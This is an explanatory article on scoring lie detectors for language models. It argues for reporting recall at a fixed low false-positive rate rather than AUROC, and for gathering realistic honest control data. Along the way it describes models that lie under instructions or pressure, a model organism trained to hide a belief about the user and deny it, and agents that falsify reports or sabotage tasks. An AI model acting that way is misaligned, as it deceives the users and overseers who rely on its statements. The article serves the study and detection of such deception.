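# Scoring Lie Detectors for Language Models at Low False-Positive Rates

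## What a lie detector outputs and how its errors are counted

A lie detector for a language model is any method that scores a response, with higher scores meant to indicate a greater chance that the response is a lie. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold, and any response that scores above it raises an alarm. Someone has to read that response and decide whether anything is wrong. Researchers hope to use such detectors to monitor models in use and to investigate them after something odd has happened.

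Nearly everything a model writes in ordinary use is honest, so false alarms are the main practical worry. Even a detector that wrongly flags only one honest response in a hundred will raise 10,000 false alarms over a million honest responses.

### What counts as a lie

A model lies when it says something it believes is false, and makes an error when it says something false that it believes is true. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it gives that answer to anyone who asks plainly, it is mistaken. If it answers Canberra when asked plainly, and Sydney only when its instructions give it a reason not to tell the truth, it is lying. The false answer is the same in both cases, so checking facts is not enough to find lies.

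People dispute whether language models believe anything in the human sense, so testers mostly use a behavioural proxy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided its answers to related questions agree.

Sources differ over what else a lie needs. The traditional definition in philosophy, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), also requires the speaker to intend that the listener believe the statement, but it does not require the statement to be false. Under this definition, a prisoner in Sartre's story "The Wall" lies when he tells his interrogators, meaning to mislead them, that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, even though the comrade happens to be there. Ren and colleagues also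 include intent in their definition, but they build it into their scenarios and do not check it case by case. They score a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, leave intent out and count a wrong answer as a lie if the model normally gets the question right.

Strategic deception is a narrower target. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. A model that obeys an instruction to answer a quiz wrongly is lying in the broad sense but probably isn't deceiving anyone strategically. A model can also deceive without lying. As *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) points out, a model can conceal a great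 deal without asserting anything false, and a lie detector scores only assertions.

### From a response to a score

Most current detectors work in one of three ways, with some hybrids.

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word). It is often linear, which means it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The weights come from training on examples of honest and dishonest text. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested one such probe that scores every token of the model's visible reply and averages the scores to give each message a single number.

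A judge is a second language model that reads and grades the transcript. Cooney and colleagues gave their judge the conversation and the first model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They removed the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) because any order to lie would appear there. The judge then gave a score from 0 to 10 for its confidence that the first model was lying. Hopkins and colleagues asked for a grade from 1 to 100.

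The third kind of detector asks the suspected model follow-up questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 48 fixed yes/no questions, most of them unrelated to the suspect statement, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. Some simply asked the model to pick yes or no at random. They asked each question separately, resetting the conversation in between, and coded the answers as zeros and ones. A logistic regression then weighted the answers to estimate the probability that the earlier statement was a lie. The method doesn't require access to activations or knowledge of the true answer. Cooney and colleagues also built a hybrid, which asks the model whether it lied in its last message and applies a probe to the activations at the token where it answers yes or no.

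A judge might output 8, a logistic regression 0.9 and a probe 3.2. These scores are on different scales, and each detector needs a threshold to determine which scores raise an alarm. Cooney and colleagues used a rule of thumb for their judge, raising an alarm at scores of 8 or more. For their other detectors, they ran the model on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, and set the threshold so that 1% of the responses raised an alarm. Pacchiardi and colleagues list the need for a threshold as a limitation of their method. A single threshold would have worked almost perfectly in many of their experiments, but some of the others would have needed a different one, and finding it requires labelled data.

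Setting each detector's threshold to give the same false-positive rate also makes different kinds of detectors comparable. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes with a judge model and with the tested model's reports about itself, all at a 1% false-positive rate. For each model, the best probe flagged more of the steps after sabotage had begun than any alternative did.

### Counting the errors in 1,000 responses

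Take 1,000 responses, of which 100 are lies and 900 are honest. To keep the arithmetic small, let the detector give only three scores.

| Score | Lies | Honest responses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 9 |
| 2 | 30 | 81 |
| 1 | 10 | 810 |

Set the threshold at 2, so that only a score of 3 raises an alarm. Every response now has one of four outcomes. The 60 lies that raise an alarm are true positives, and the 40 that slip through are false negatives. Among the honest responses, 9 raise an alarm (false positives) and 891 do not (true negatives). All the usual measures come from these four counts:

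- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of lies that raise an alarm: 60/100 = 60%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest items that raise an alarm: 9/900 = 1%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real lies: 60/69 = 87%.
- Accuracy is the share of all responses on which the detector is right: (60 + 891)/1,000 = 95.1%.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and of the share of honest items left unflagged: (60% + 99%)/2 = 79.5%.

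With the threshold lowered to 1, the detector catches 30 more lies but also raises 81 more false alarms. The last row below is for a detector that never raises an alarm.

| Alarm on | Recall | FPR | Precision | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 2 | 60% | 1% | 87% | 95.1% | 79.5% |
| Scores above 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | undefined | 90% | 50% |

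Accuracy is nearly useless here, because a detector that flags nothing scores 90%, the same as one that catches nine lies in ten. Balanced accuracy gives the detector that flags nothing only 50%. But it is higher at the looser threshold, where half the alarms are false, and someone with little time to read alarms might well prefer the stricter one. Very different detectors can also have the same balanced accuracy. The judge that Cooney and colleagues tested scored 0.82 on models they had trained to lie. A detector with 64% recall and no false alarms would get that score, and so would one that caught every lie but flagged 36% of honest responses.

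Unlike recall and the FPR, precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are lies in the setting where the detector is used. Recall is computed only from lies and the FPR only from honest items, so adding another 9,000 honest responses of the same sort would change neither. Precision would fall, because the detector would falsely flag some of the new responses and there would be no new lies to catch. The base rate in the example is 10%, but a tester who chose that mix for convenience can't use it to infer the base rate in other settings.

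### The ROC curve

Each threshold gives one FPR and one recall. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how these change as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest, with FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis.

With the threshold at 3, no response in the example raises an alarm, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner, where FPR and recall are both 0%. Lowering the threshold to 2 gives an FPR of 1% and a recall of 60%. The next step gives 10% and 90%, and once every response raises an alarm, the curve ends in the top right corner at 100% and 100%. A detector with finer scores would have a curve with many small steps instead of three. If the scores were random, the curve would follow the diagonal, since each lowering of the threshold would flag the same fraction of the lies as of the honest responses. A perfect detector's curve runs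 straight up the left edge and then along the top.

AUROC is the area under this curve, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest item, with ties counting as half. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The lie scores higher in 60 × 891 + 30 × 810 = 77,760 of them, and another 11,070 are ties, which count as 5,535. The total is 83,295, so the AUROC is 83,295 / 90,000 ≈ 0.93.

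AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen one. But it can hide weak performance at strict thresholds. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by software agents, reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 that caught 18.9% of the positive cases at a 1% FPR.

### Why testers cause the lies, and why they need two kinds of honest item

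Measuring recall requires a set of known lies, which are hard to obtain. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, because a label requires a claim about what the model believed. A false sentence found in ordinary use rarely comes with evidence for such a claim. So researchers first establish what the model believes, then give it a reason to state the opposite.

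The simplest way to get a model to lie is to instruct it to. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses data in which a reply counts as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise gets right. A subtler way is to put the model under pressure. Ren and colleagues gave models roles in which honesty conflicts with the job, such as drafting a press statement, and separately asked about the same fact in neutral terms. The ten models in their main comparison lied in 27% to 63% of cases, which gives testers plenty of lies to test a detector on.

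The most extensive intervention is to train a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show some behaviour so that researchers can study it. Cooney and colleagues trained one to believe that its user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asks for a French translation, the model chooses feminine word endings in its reasoning. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the answer and then replies that it has no information. The researchers discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

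All these methods produce lies specifically for a dataset, and such lies may differ from those a model tells unprompted. Role-play is a particular problem because a model can adopt personas that hold very different claims to be true, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*.

The test set then needs honest responses similar to the lies. If every lie concerned crime and every honest answer concerned cooking, a detector that only recognised the topic of crime would get a perfect score. For each trivia question in their main test set, Cooney and colleagues generated one answer with a prompt that encourages honesty and one with a prompt that encourages lying. For the model organism with the hidden belief about gender, the honest responses are answers to questions in the same format on topics where it has no secret, such as the user's age or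 hair colour.

Matched responses are a poor guide to false alarms in use, because trivia answers written under instructions to be honest differ from responses to everyday requests for code, recipes and travel plans. Estimating false alarms requires honest control data, meaning ordinary responses, presumed honest, that resemble those the detector will score in use. The matched responses are still needed, because a detector that reacts to any strange prompt would score very well if tested only on constructed lies and ordinary responses.

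Cooney and colleagues use both kinds of honest responses. They set thresholds that give a 1% FPR on the Alpaca responses, then compute balanced accuracy on the lies and their matched honest responses. At the same threshold, the detector may flag a quite different share of the matched honest responses, so an FPR is hard to interpret unless the tester says which honest responses it was measured on.

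The tester works in a fixed order, choosing the measure first so that results can't influence the choice. The tester then gathers control data that resemble the intended use, sets the threshold on them, and checks on new data that the false-positive rate (FPR) holds. Finally, the tester calculates precision from recall, the checked FPR and an estimate of the base rate, and writes the report.

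## Choosing the measure: AUROC or recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A tester who wants to sum up a detector in one number usually chooses between AUROC and recall at a fixed FPR, such as 1%. Recall at 1% FPR is the height of the ROC curve at one point near its left edge, while AUROC is the curve's average height over all FPRs from 0% to 100%. Only a hundredth of that range lies below 1% FPR. Half of it covers thresholds that flag more than half of all honest responses, which nobody screening ordinary traffic would choose.

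### How much recall an AUROC guarantees

Suppose a detector has AUROC A, and its curve has recall r at FPR f. To the left of f the curve can be no higher than r, because recall never falls as the threshold comes down. To the right it can be no higher than 1. The area under the curve is therefore at most r × f + 1 × (1 − f), which gives

A ≤ 1 − f(1 − r), and so r ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/f.

At a false-positive rate (FPR) of f, recall can fall below 100% by as much as the detector's shortfall from a perfect AUROC divided by f, so a small f allows a large loss. At 1% FPR, each 0.001 missing from the AUROC can lower recall by up to 10 percentage points.

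| AUROC | Guaranteed recall at 10% FPR | At 5% FPR | At 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.98 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.995 | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 90% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can catch no lies at a 1% false-positive rate. This happens if, out of 10,000 honest responses, 101 score above every lie and the other 9,899 score below every lie. Each lie then outscores 98.99% of the honest responses, so the AUROC rounds to 0.99. But a threshold that allows only 100 false alarms, or 1%, catches no lies. Allowing one more false alarm lets the threshold drop far enough to catch every lie.

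A detector with a low AUROC can still be useful. If 70% of lies score above every honest response and the other 30% score below every honest response, the AUROC is only 0.70, but the detector catches 70% of lies with no false alarms. If recall is r at FPR f, it is at least r at every higher FPR, so the AUROC, A, is at least r(1 − f). Recall at FPR f can therefore be at most A/(1 − f). At 1% FPR, an AUROC of 0.70 is compatible with any recall from 0% to 71%, and an AUROC of 0.99 is compatible with any recall from 0% to 100%.

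### Three detectors with an AUROC of 0.95

Those examples are extreme, and real scores usually overlap more smoothly. But even when both sets of scores are normally distributed, detectors with the same AUROC can have very different recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

Let honest scores have mean 0 and standard deviation h, and let lie scores have mean m and standard deviation l. The difference between a random lie's score and a random honest item's score is itself normal, with mean m and standard deviation √(h² + l²). AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

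AUROC = Φ(m / √(h² + l²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Since Φ(1.645) = 0.95, an AUROC of 0.95 requires m = 1.645 × √(h² + l²). One percent of honest scores exceed 2.326h, which is therefore the threshold for 1% FPR. Recall is the share of lies above it:

Recall at 1% FPR = Φ((m − 2.326h) / l).

With equal spreads, h = l = 1, the mean lie score m is 1.645 × √2 = 2.326. The threshold is also 2.326, so half of the lies score above it. If honest scores have twice the spread of lie scores (h = 2, l = 1), m rises to 1.645 × √5 = 3.678, but the threshold rises further, to 4.653. Recall is then Φ(−0.97), or about 16.5%. If honest scores have half the spread of lie scores (h = 1, l = 2), m is again 3.678, but the threshold stays at 2.326, and recall is Φ(0.68), or about 75%.

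| Spread of honest scores | Recall at 10% FPR | At 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as lies | 85% | 50% | 22% |
| Twice that of lies | 87% | 16.5% | 0.6% |
| Half that of lies | 88% | 75% | 62% |

At 10% FPR, the three detectors catch nearly the same share of lies. At 0.1%, one still catches most lies and another catches almost none. That failure is a realistic worry for lie detection. Ordinary traffic mixes code, recipes, fiction and much else, while the lies in a test often come from one narrow dataset, so the scores for honest text could easily be more spread out than the scores for lies.

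### AUROC and recall in published tests

*AgentDecept* ran nine models as agents on 477 variants of everyday tasks in simulated apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. Each variant put pressure on the agent, for example through an order from management, a corrupted file or a cap on queries, and had a counterpart without the pressure. A judge model compared what the agent told the user with the record of what it had seen and done, voting three times on each run. An explicit claim that the record contradicts counts as falsification. The judge did not establish what the agent believed, so falsification is close to lying but not the same.

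To test detection, the researchers replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a logistic-regression probe on its activations. These activations come from a model reading the report and may not resemble those of the model that wrote it. The probe scores every token the agent wrote, and the run receives the highest of these scores. The test set had 37 Gemini agent runs with falsification and 295 without.

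The falsification probe mentioned earlier had an AUROC of 0.979 and recall of 18.9% at 1% FPR. Its recall rose to 56.8% at 2% FPR and 100% at 5%, with false alarms counted per turn and recall per run. All 37 runs scored above the level that 5% of neutral turns exceed, but only 7 scored above the level that 1% exceed. These figures are rough because there are so few positives. The 95% interval (Wilson's method, treating the threshold as fixed) is about 9% to 34% for recall at 1% FPR and 41% to 71% at 2%. The intervals don't overlap, so the steep rise is unlikely to be noise.

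A tester who chooses the FPR after seeing those results could report that the probe catches a fifth of falsifications, more than half, or all of them. The FPR has to be fixed beforehand, and it makes sense to base it on how many alarms people can review. If reviewers can handle 50 false alarms a day and the model gives 10,000 honest responses a day, the target FPR is 0.5%.

Detectors can also have the same AUROC but perform differently at a strict threshold. On the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, their reply-averaging probe and their "did you lie?" probe both had a median AUROC of 0.75. At thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate on Alpaca, the reply-averaging probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 and the "did you lie?" probe 0.65. These figures correspond to recall about 4 and 30 percentage points, respectively, above the false-positive rate on matched honest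 responses.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, compared AUROC with recall more systematically, though for other targets than lies. The audit covers four prediction problems:

- whether an input is high-stakes
- whether a model will refuse a request, judged before it writes anything
- whether an agent will carry out an instruction that an attacker planted in a tool's output
- whether a browser agent will fail its task

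For each problem, Gao built one monitor from visible information such as the text, one from activations and one from both. Gao then used separate calibration data to set thresholds strict enough to give 95% confidence that the false-positive rate would stay below 5% or 10%, and fixed them before computing results on the test data.

| Target | Monitor | AUROC | Recall at 5% target (actual FPR) | Recall at 10% target (actual FPR) |
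|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | Visible information | 0.940 | 38% (0.3%) | 67% (5.0%) |
| High-stakes input | Activations | 0.945 | 50% (1.0%) | 65% (2.0%) |
| High-stakes input | Both | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusal | Visible information | 0.899 | 61% (4.7%) | 74% (11.8%) |
| Refusal | Activations | 0.934 | 72% (1.8%) | 78% (8.7%) |
| Refusal | Both | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
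| Planted instruction | Activations | 0.803 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
| Task failure | Activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

On high-stakes inputs, the three AUROCs lie within 0.02 of each other, while recall at the 5% target ranges from 38% to 64%. These recalls are hard to compare directly because the monitor with the lowest recall also raised the fewest false alarms. The actual FPRs were also well below the target, so a looser threshold would have raised recall. Still, 64% recall at 0.7% FPR is clearly better than 38% at 0.3% for most purposes, and the AUROCs, 0.957 and 0.940, barely reflect the difference. For task failure, Gao had only 23 independent negative cases for calibration, too few to support any threshold, so there is no recall figure to report alongside the AUROC of 0.874.

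The audit's most quoted contrast deserves some caution because its two numbers come from different ROC curves. For planted instructions, a monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 cases at the 5% target. Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts and the recall over groups of ten attempts at the same task. The activation monitor in the table, with both numbers computed over groups, caught 2 of the 38.

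In one experiment, AUROC and recall moved in opposite directions. Gao retrained the refusal monitor specifically for FPRs from 0% to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while recall at the 10% target rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual FPR dropped from 8.7% to 6.7%. Someone choosing between the two versions by AUROC would have kept the one that did worse at the 10% target. Gao had already looked at the test results by then and treats the finding as exploratory. In a variant trained for the 5% target, recall fell from 72% to 57%, so training for low FPRs does not always improve recall there.

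### Other single-number measures

Balanced accuracy equals (1 + recall − FPR)/2, so a percentage point of recall counts as much as a percentage point of FPR. When nearly all responses are honest, a point of FPR involves far more responses than a point of recall. If the tester fixes the FPR at 1% and uses the same honest items throughout, balanced accuracy is recall on a different scale, and recall is easier to understand. If the threshold is free to move, balanced accuracy can rise even when the additional false positives far outnumber the additional lies caught.

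The same problem came up earlier in research on membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. They have the same balanced accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone. A real attack tested in the paper had a balanced accuracy of 60% but identified no training examples at 0.1% FPR. It was good at recognising examples that were not in the training data but bad at recognising those that were. A lie detector could reach a respectable balanced accuracy in the same way, by confidently classifying the most obviously honest responses as honest.

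Recall at a default threshold of 0.5 is a worse measure, at least when no FPR accompanies it. A probe's scores can all shift on new material, so 0.5 may be a poor cut-off even for the many probes whose outputs resemble probabilities. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports recall at 0.5 next to AUROC for probes on several kinds of lie. In one set, models gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects because the context was harmful. A logistic-regression probe caught 76% of those lies, but its AUROC was 0.31, which is worse than chance. By the bound A ≥ r(1 − f), where A is AUROC, r is recall and f is FPR, its FPR must have been at least 1 − 0.31/0.76, or 59%. Another probe had 100% recall and an AUROC of 0.54, so its FPR was at least 46%. Reporting the FPR at the same threshold avoids the problem. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack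 on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) does this, giving recall and FPR at 0.5 along with AUROC and recall at 1% FPR.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equal to 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Like precision, it changes with the share of honest responses in the test set. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, the stricter threshold gives an F1 of 0.71. Adding 9,000 honest responses lowers it to 0.46.

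F1 also depends on how the threshold is chosen. *DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of machine-written text at two thresholds, one that maximised recall minus FPR on the training data and one set for 1% FPR. At the first, a simple detector based on the text's likelihood had an F1 of 66.9 out of 100, clearly better than the 54.2 of Fast-DetectGPT, a more elaborate statistical method. At the second, where false alarms have to be rare, the simple detector did worse, with 38.1 against 42.4.

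The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is more contested. This curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Many researchers hold that AUPRC is better than AUROC whenever positives are rare, as lies are. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They searched more than 1.5 million papers with a language model's help and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

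McDermott and colleagues write both areas as averages over the positives, here the lies, with the threshold set at each lie's score in turn. AUROC is 1 minus the average FPR at those thresholds, and AUPRC is 1 minus the average share of alarms that are false. A false alarm near the top of the ranking, where there are few alarms, therefore lowers AUPRC much more than one further down, whereas AUROC gives every misordered pair the same weight. They conclude that the choice should depend on how harmful each kind of error is, not on how rare positives are. They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind and for cases where misses are especially harmful, and AUPRC where false positives are especially harmful and fairness between groups is not a concern.

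The last description fits a monitor with little reviewing time fairly well, so their paper is not an argument against AUPRC for lie detection. The problem with AUPRC is that it depends on the proportion of lies in the test set. In the earlier example with 101 honest responses at the top of the ranking, AUPRC is 0.31 if the test set has 100 lies and 0.95 if it has 10,000. In both cases, AUROC is 0.99 and recall at 1% FPR is zero. Testers choose how many lies to construct, so an AUPRC from a constructed dataset partly reflects that choice. Carlini and colleagues prefer ROC curves for the related reason that the true share of positives is often unknown. McDermott and colleagues also prove that AUPRC can favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. In lie detection, it might therefore favour a detector tuned to the kind of task where the tester happened to collect the most lies.

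Partial AUROC comes closest to the aim. It is the area under the ROC curve from 0% FPR up to a cap, such as 1%, and dividing it by the cap gives the average recall over that range. *LeakBoost* (2026), a membership-inference paper, reports it alongside recall at low FPR on the grounds that a summary over a range is more stable than a single point. That seems right for a curve as steep as the one in AgentDecept, where a small shift in the threshold changes recall a lot. Because recall never falls as FPR rises, the average is also a conservative estimate of recall at the cap. But it doesn't describe performance at any one threshold, which makes it harder to explain to the people who will read the alarms. It also depends on the same few high-scoring honest items as recall at a fixed FPR, so it is better reported alongside that measure than in place of it.

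### Where AUROC is the better choice

Moustafa and colleagues had good reason to make AUROC their main measure. They wanted to know which layers of a model, and which kinds of training data, carry a signal that separates lies from honest answers. Scoring probes at a fixed threshold could hide that signal, because a probe can rank responses well even when its scores are too high or too low for the threshold. They acknowledge that a detector in use needs strict limits on false positives, and leave those to future work.

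AUROC also showed that most probes in their results had a reversed signal on one type of lie. When models falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, these probes had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 and recall at or near zero. AUROCs that far below 0.5 mean that the probes ranked these lies below honest answers quite consistently. Judged by recall alone, the probes would seem to have found no signal.

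Small samples are another reason to prefer AUROC, which compares every lie with every honest response, whereas recall at 1% FPR depends heavily on the few honest responses that set the threshold. In the equal-spread example above, with 100 lies and 1,000 honest responses, the standard error is about 0.01 for AUROC and about 7 percentage points for recall at 1% FPR. Nearly half of the variance in recall comes from the threshold, which depends on roughly the ten highest-scoring honest responses. Part of the difference in standard errors is due to scale, since a change of 0.01 in AUROC corresponds to about 5.5 points of recall in this example. With only 100 honest responses, however, a single response sets the threshold, so AUROC is a much safer basis for comparing two detectors.

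A tester can reasonably use AUROC early on to discard weak layers or training sets, then switch to recall at a fixed FPR once a few candidates remain. Switching too late is risky, because filtering by AUROC could discard a detector like the one above, which catches 70% of lies with no false alarms. Carlini and colleagues also recommend always plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On ordinary axes, FPRs below 1% take up only a hundredth of the width. On logarithmic axes, the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%, which makes it easy to see where two curves cross.

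### How low-FPR reporting reached lie detection

Carlini and colleagues note that computer security researchers had long judged detectors at low FPRs, citing work on spam, malware, network intrusion and targeted phishing that goes back to 1998. Membership-inference researchers mostly reported accuracy or AUROC until Carlini and colleagues asked them to report recall at FPRs such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Most earlier attacks did poorly by that measure, and the rankings changed. For example, an attack with 53.5% accuracy did better at low FPRs than one with 59.5%, which failed completely.

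*ImpMIA* (2025) describes recall at low FPR as the primary measure in recent work. It illustrates why with two attacks that both have an AUROC of about 0.81, one of which fails at low FPRs. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) calls recall at low FPR the most suitable measure for comparing attacks.

The reasoning applies only partly to lie detectors. A privacy attack succeeds if it exposes a handful of people, even if it misses everyone else. A lie detector that catches 1% of lies with almost no false alarms has mostly failed, because the other 99% may do harm. Lie detectors therefore need both a low FPR and high recall. A tester who reports recall at 0.001% FPR because privacy researchers do may be using a stricter limit on false alarms than anyone needs, so that the detector catches fewer lies.

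Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the method and could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average scores of whole responses. Correcting the threshold lowered recall on the role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%, but it would not change an AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold.

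## Gathering honest control data

A lie detector can separate lies from matched honest responses and still raise too many alarms on honest control data, or the other way round. Take two invented detectors, each at a fixed threshold:

| | Lies flagged | Matched honest answers flagged | Control responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 2% | 12% |
| Detector B | 90% | 70% | 1% |

Detector A tends to react when a model does something other than recall a fact. It rarely flags honest trivia answers, which are plain recall, but it flags enough code, poetry and trip planning to raise 1,200 false alarms in every 10,000 ordinary responses. Detector B reacts to unusual instructions about how to behave. These accompany both the lies and the honest trivia answers, so B flags both, but they seldom accompany ordinary requests. A tester would approve A after checking only the matched responses,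 or B after checking only the control data.

Detector A resembles a real probe that Levy (2024) trained on true statements and lies, using the small model Mistral-7B, in *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?* The probe separated requested facts from requested lies well, but it also fired on fiction, simple reasoning problems and correct code. It reacted strongly while the model wrote a Python function to print "do as i say" ten times, and much less when the phrase was "hello world". Levy suggests that the probe detects anything other than the retrieval of familiar facts.

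### Sources of control data

The best control data are a random sample of the traffic the detector will monitor, since the sample will have the same mix of users, languages, system prompts and tools. It should come from unfiltered logs, because filtering for quality or safety removes many of the odd responses that cause false alarms. This traffic doesn't exist before launch, and outside researchers seldom have access to it.

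Public chat logs are the next best source, but they differ from one another. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested monitors for harmful requests, with thresholds that flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Language may explain part of the gap, since 46% of the WildChat prompts were in English compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts, but the collections also differ in other ways. Someone who had only WildChat would have underestimated the false-positive rate (FPR) on LMSYS-Chat-1M by a factor of 2.0 to 3.6.

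Control data that a tester writes from templates are even riskier. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a guardrail based on text similarity flagged none of the 192 legitimate replies used for calibration, but it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's after the request templates and source formats changed.

The monitored model should write the control replies, whatever the source of the prompts, because a probe may score text differently when the model only reads it. Chat logs usually contain another model's replies, so the tester should keep the prompts and generate new replies with the same system prompt, sampling settings and reasoning mode as in deployment. This is harder for long conversations, because the user's later messages respond to what the old model wrote. A common compromise is to keep the earlier turns and regenerate only the last reply. If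 the detection method uses follow-up questions, the tester also has to ask them after every control reply.

The length of a text affects its score. *AgentDecept* gives each run the highest score of any token, so a longer text has more chances to produce a high one. Suppose each honest token has a 1 in 6,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A reply of 60 tokens then raises a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 600 tokens about 9.5% of the time. Real token scores are correlated, so the increase would be smaller, but a threshold set on short replies would still be too low for long ones. Averaging over tokens tends to have the opposite effect. The averages of short replies vary more, so a threshold set on them may be higher than necessary for long replies.

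Testing a lie detector on agents requires separate control data, with tool calls, error messages and long histories. *AgentDecept* measures its FPR on turns from runs without pressure. *Telling FIBS* uses every step of runs in which the agent had only its legitimate task, plus the steps before sabotage began in the other runs. Those earlier steps are less representative of ordinary use, because the agents had already read a secret instruction to do something else. Long histories can also cause false positives when the agent is honest. This happened on one set of long coding tasks with broad follow-up questions, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, so the researchers switched to a narrower question about a hidden side task. Control data with only short chats would not have revealed the problem.

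### Calibrating on Alpaca

Many researchers set their thresholds on Alpaca instead of these sources. Stanford researchers published it in 2023, with about 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had written. A typical instruction is to give three tips for staying healthy. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used Alpaca to set the 1% false-positive thresholds for three detectors: the reply-averaging probe, the "did you lie?" probe and a version of Pacchiardi and colleagues' unrelated questions. For the "did you lie?" probe, they asked the model the same question after each Alpaca reply.

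*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) subtracts each probe's median Alpaca score from its other scores, which gives different probes a common zero. The median describes a typical Alpaca response, so it doesn't show how often the probe would raise a false alarm at a strict threshold.

Alpaca is free and public, and most of its tasks give a model no reason to lie. Because so many papers use it, a threshold set on Alpaca also makes their results easier to compare. But each item is a single short request in English, with no system prompt, earlier conversation, long document or tools. Users rarely argue with the model, catch it in a mistake or ask it to stay in character for an hour. The 1% false-positive rate therefore applies only to Alpaca, and a test report should call it "1% FPR on Alpaca". A tester with access to real traffic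 can report recall at two thresholds, one set on Alpaca for comparison with other papers and one set on real traffic for use.

### Honest content that sets detectors off

Some honest responses have a lot in common with lies, and a tester should collect them deliberately:

- **Fiction and role-play** contain statements that the model would deny if asked directly. Natarajan and colleagues found that their baseline probe flagged many innocuous pieces of fiction.
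- **Talk about deception** includes articles on fraud, summaries of a liar's testimony and lists of common myths. Levy's probe fired while the model described a misconception and stopped when the model turned to the facts.
- **Refusals** are full of negations and statements about what the model can't or won't do. Levy's probe fired on the answer "No" to "Do you like dogs?" but not on "Yes", and it often fired when the model said it had no personal preferences.
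- **Corrected mistakes** leave a false statement in the conversation next to the model's admission that it was false. A judge that looks for contradictions may take this for a lie, even though the model believed the statement when it made it.
- **Persuasive writing on request** is one-sided, so it can conflict with what the model says in a neutral context. The user who asked for a sales pitch knows this.

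A probe can flag an honest response as deceptive when the situation calls for a lie. Natarajan and colleagues describe a scenario about Boeing in which telling the truth conflicted with loyalty. The model told the truth, and the baseline probe flagged it. They suspect that the probe classifies truth-telling as deceptive when the model's role calls for lying.

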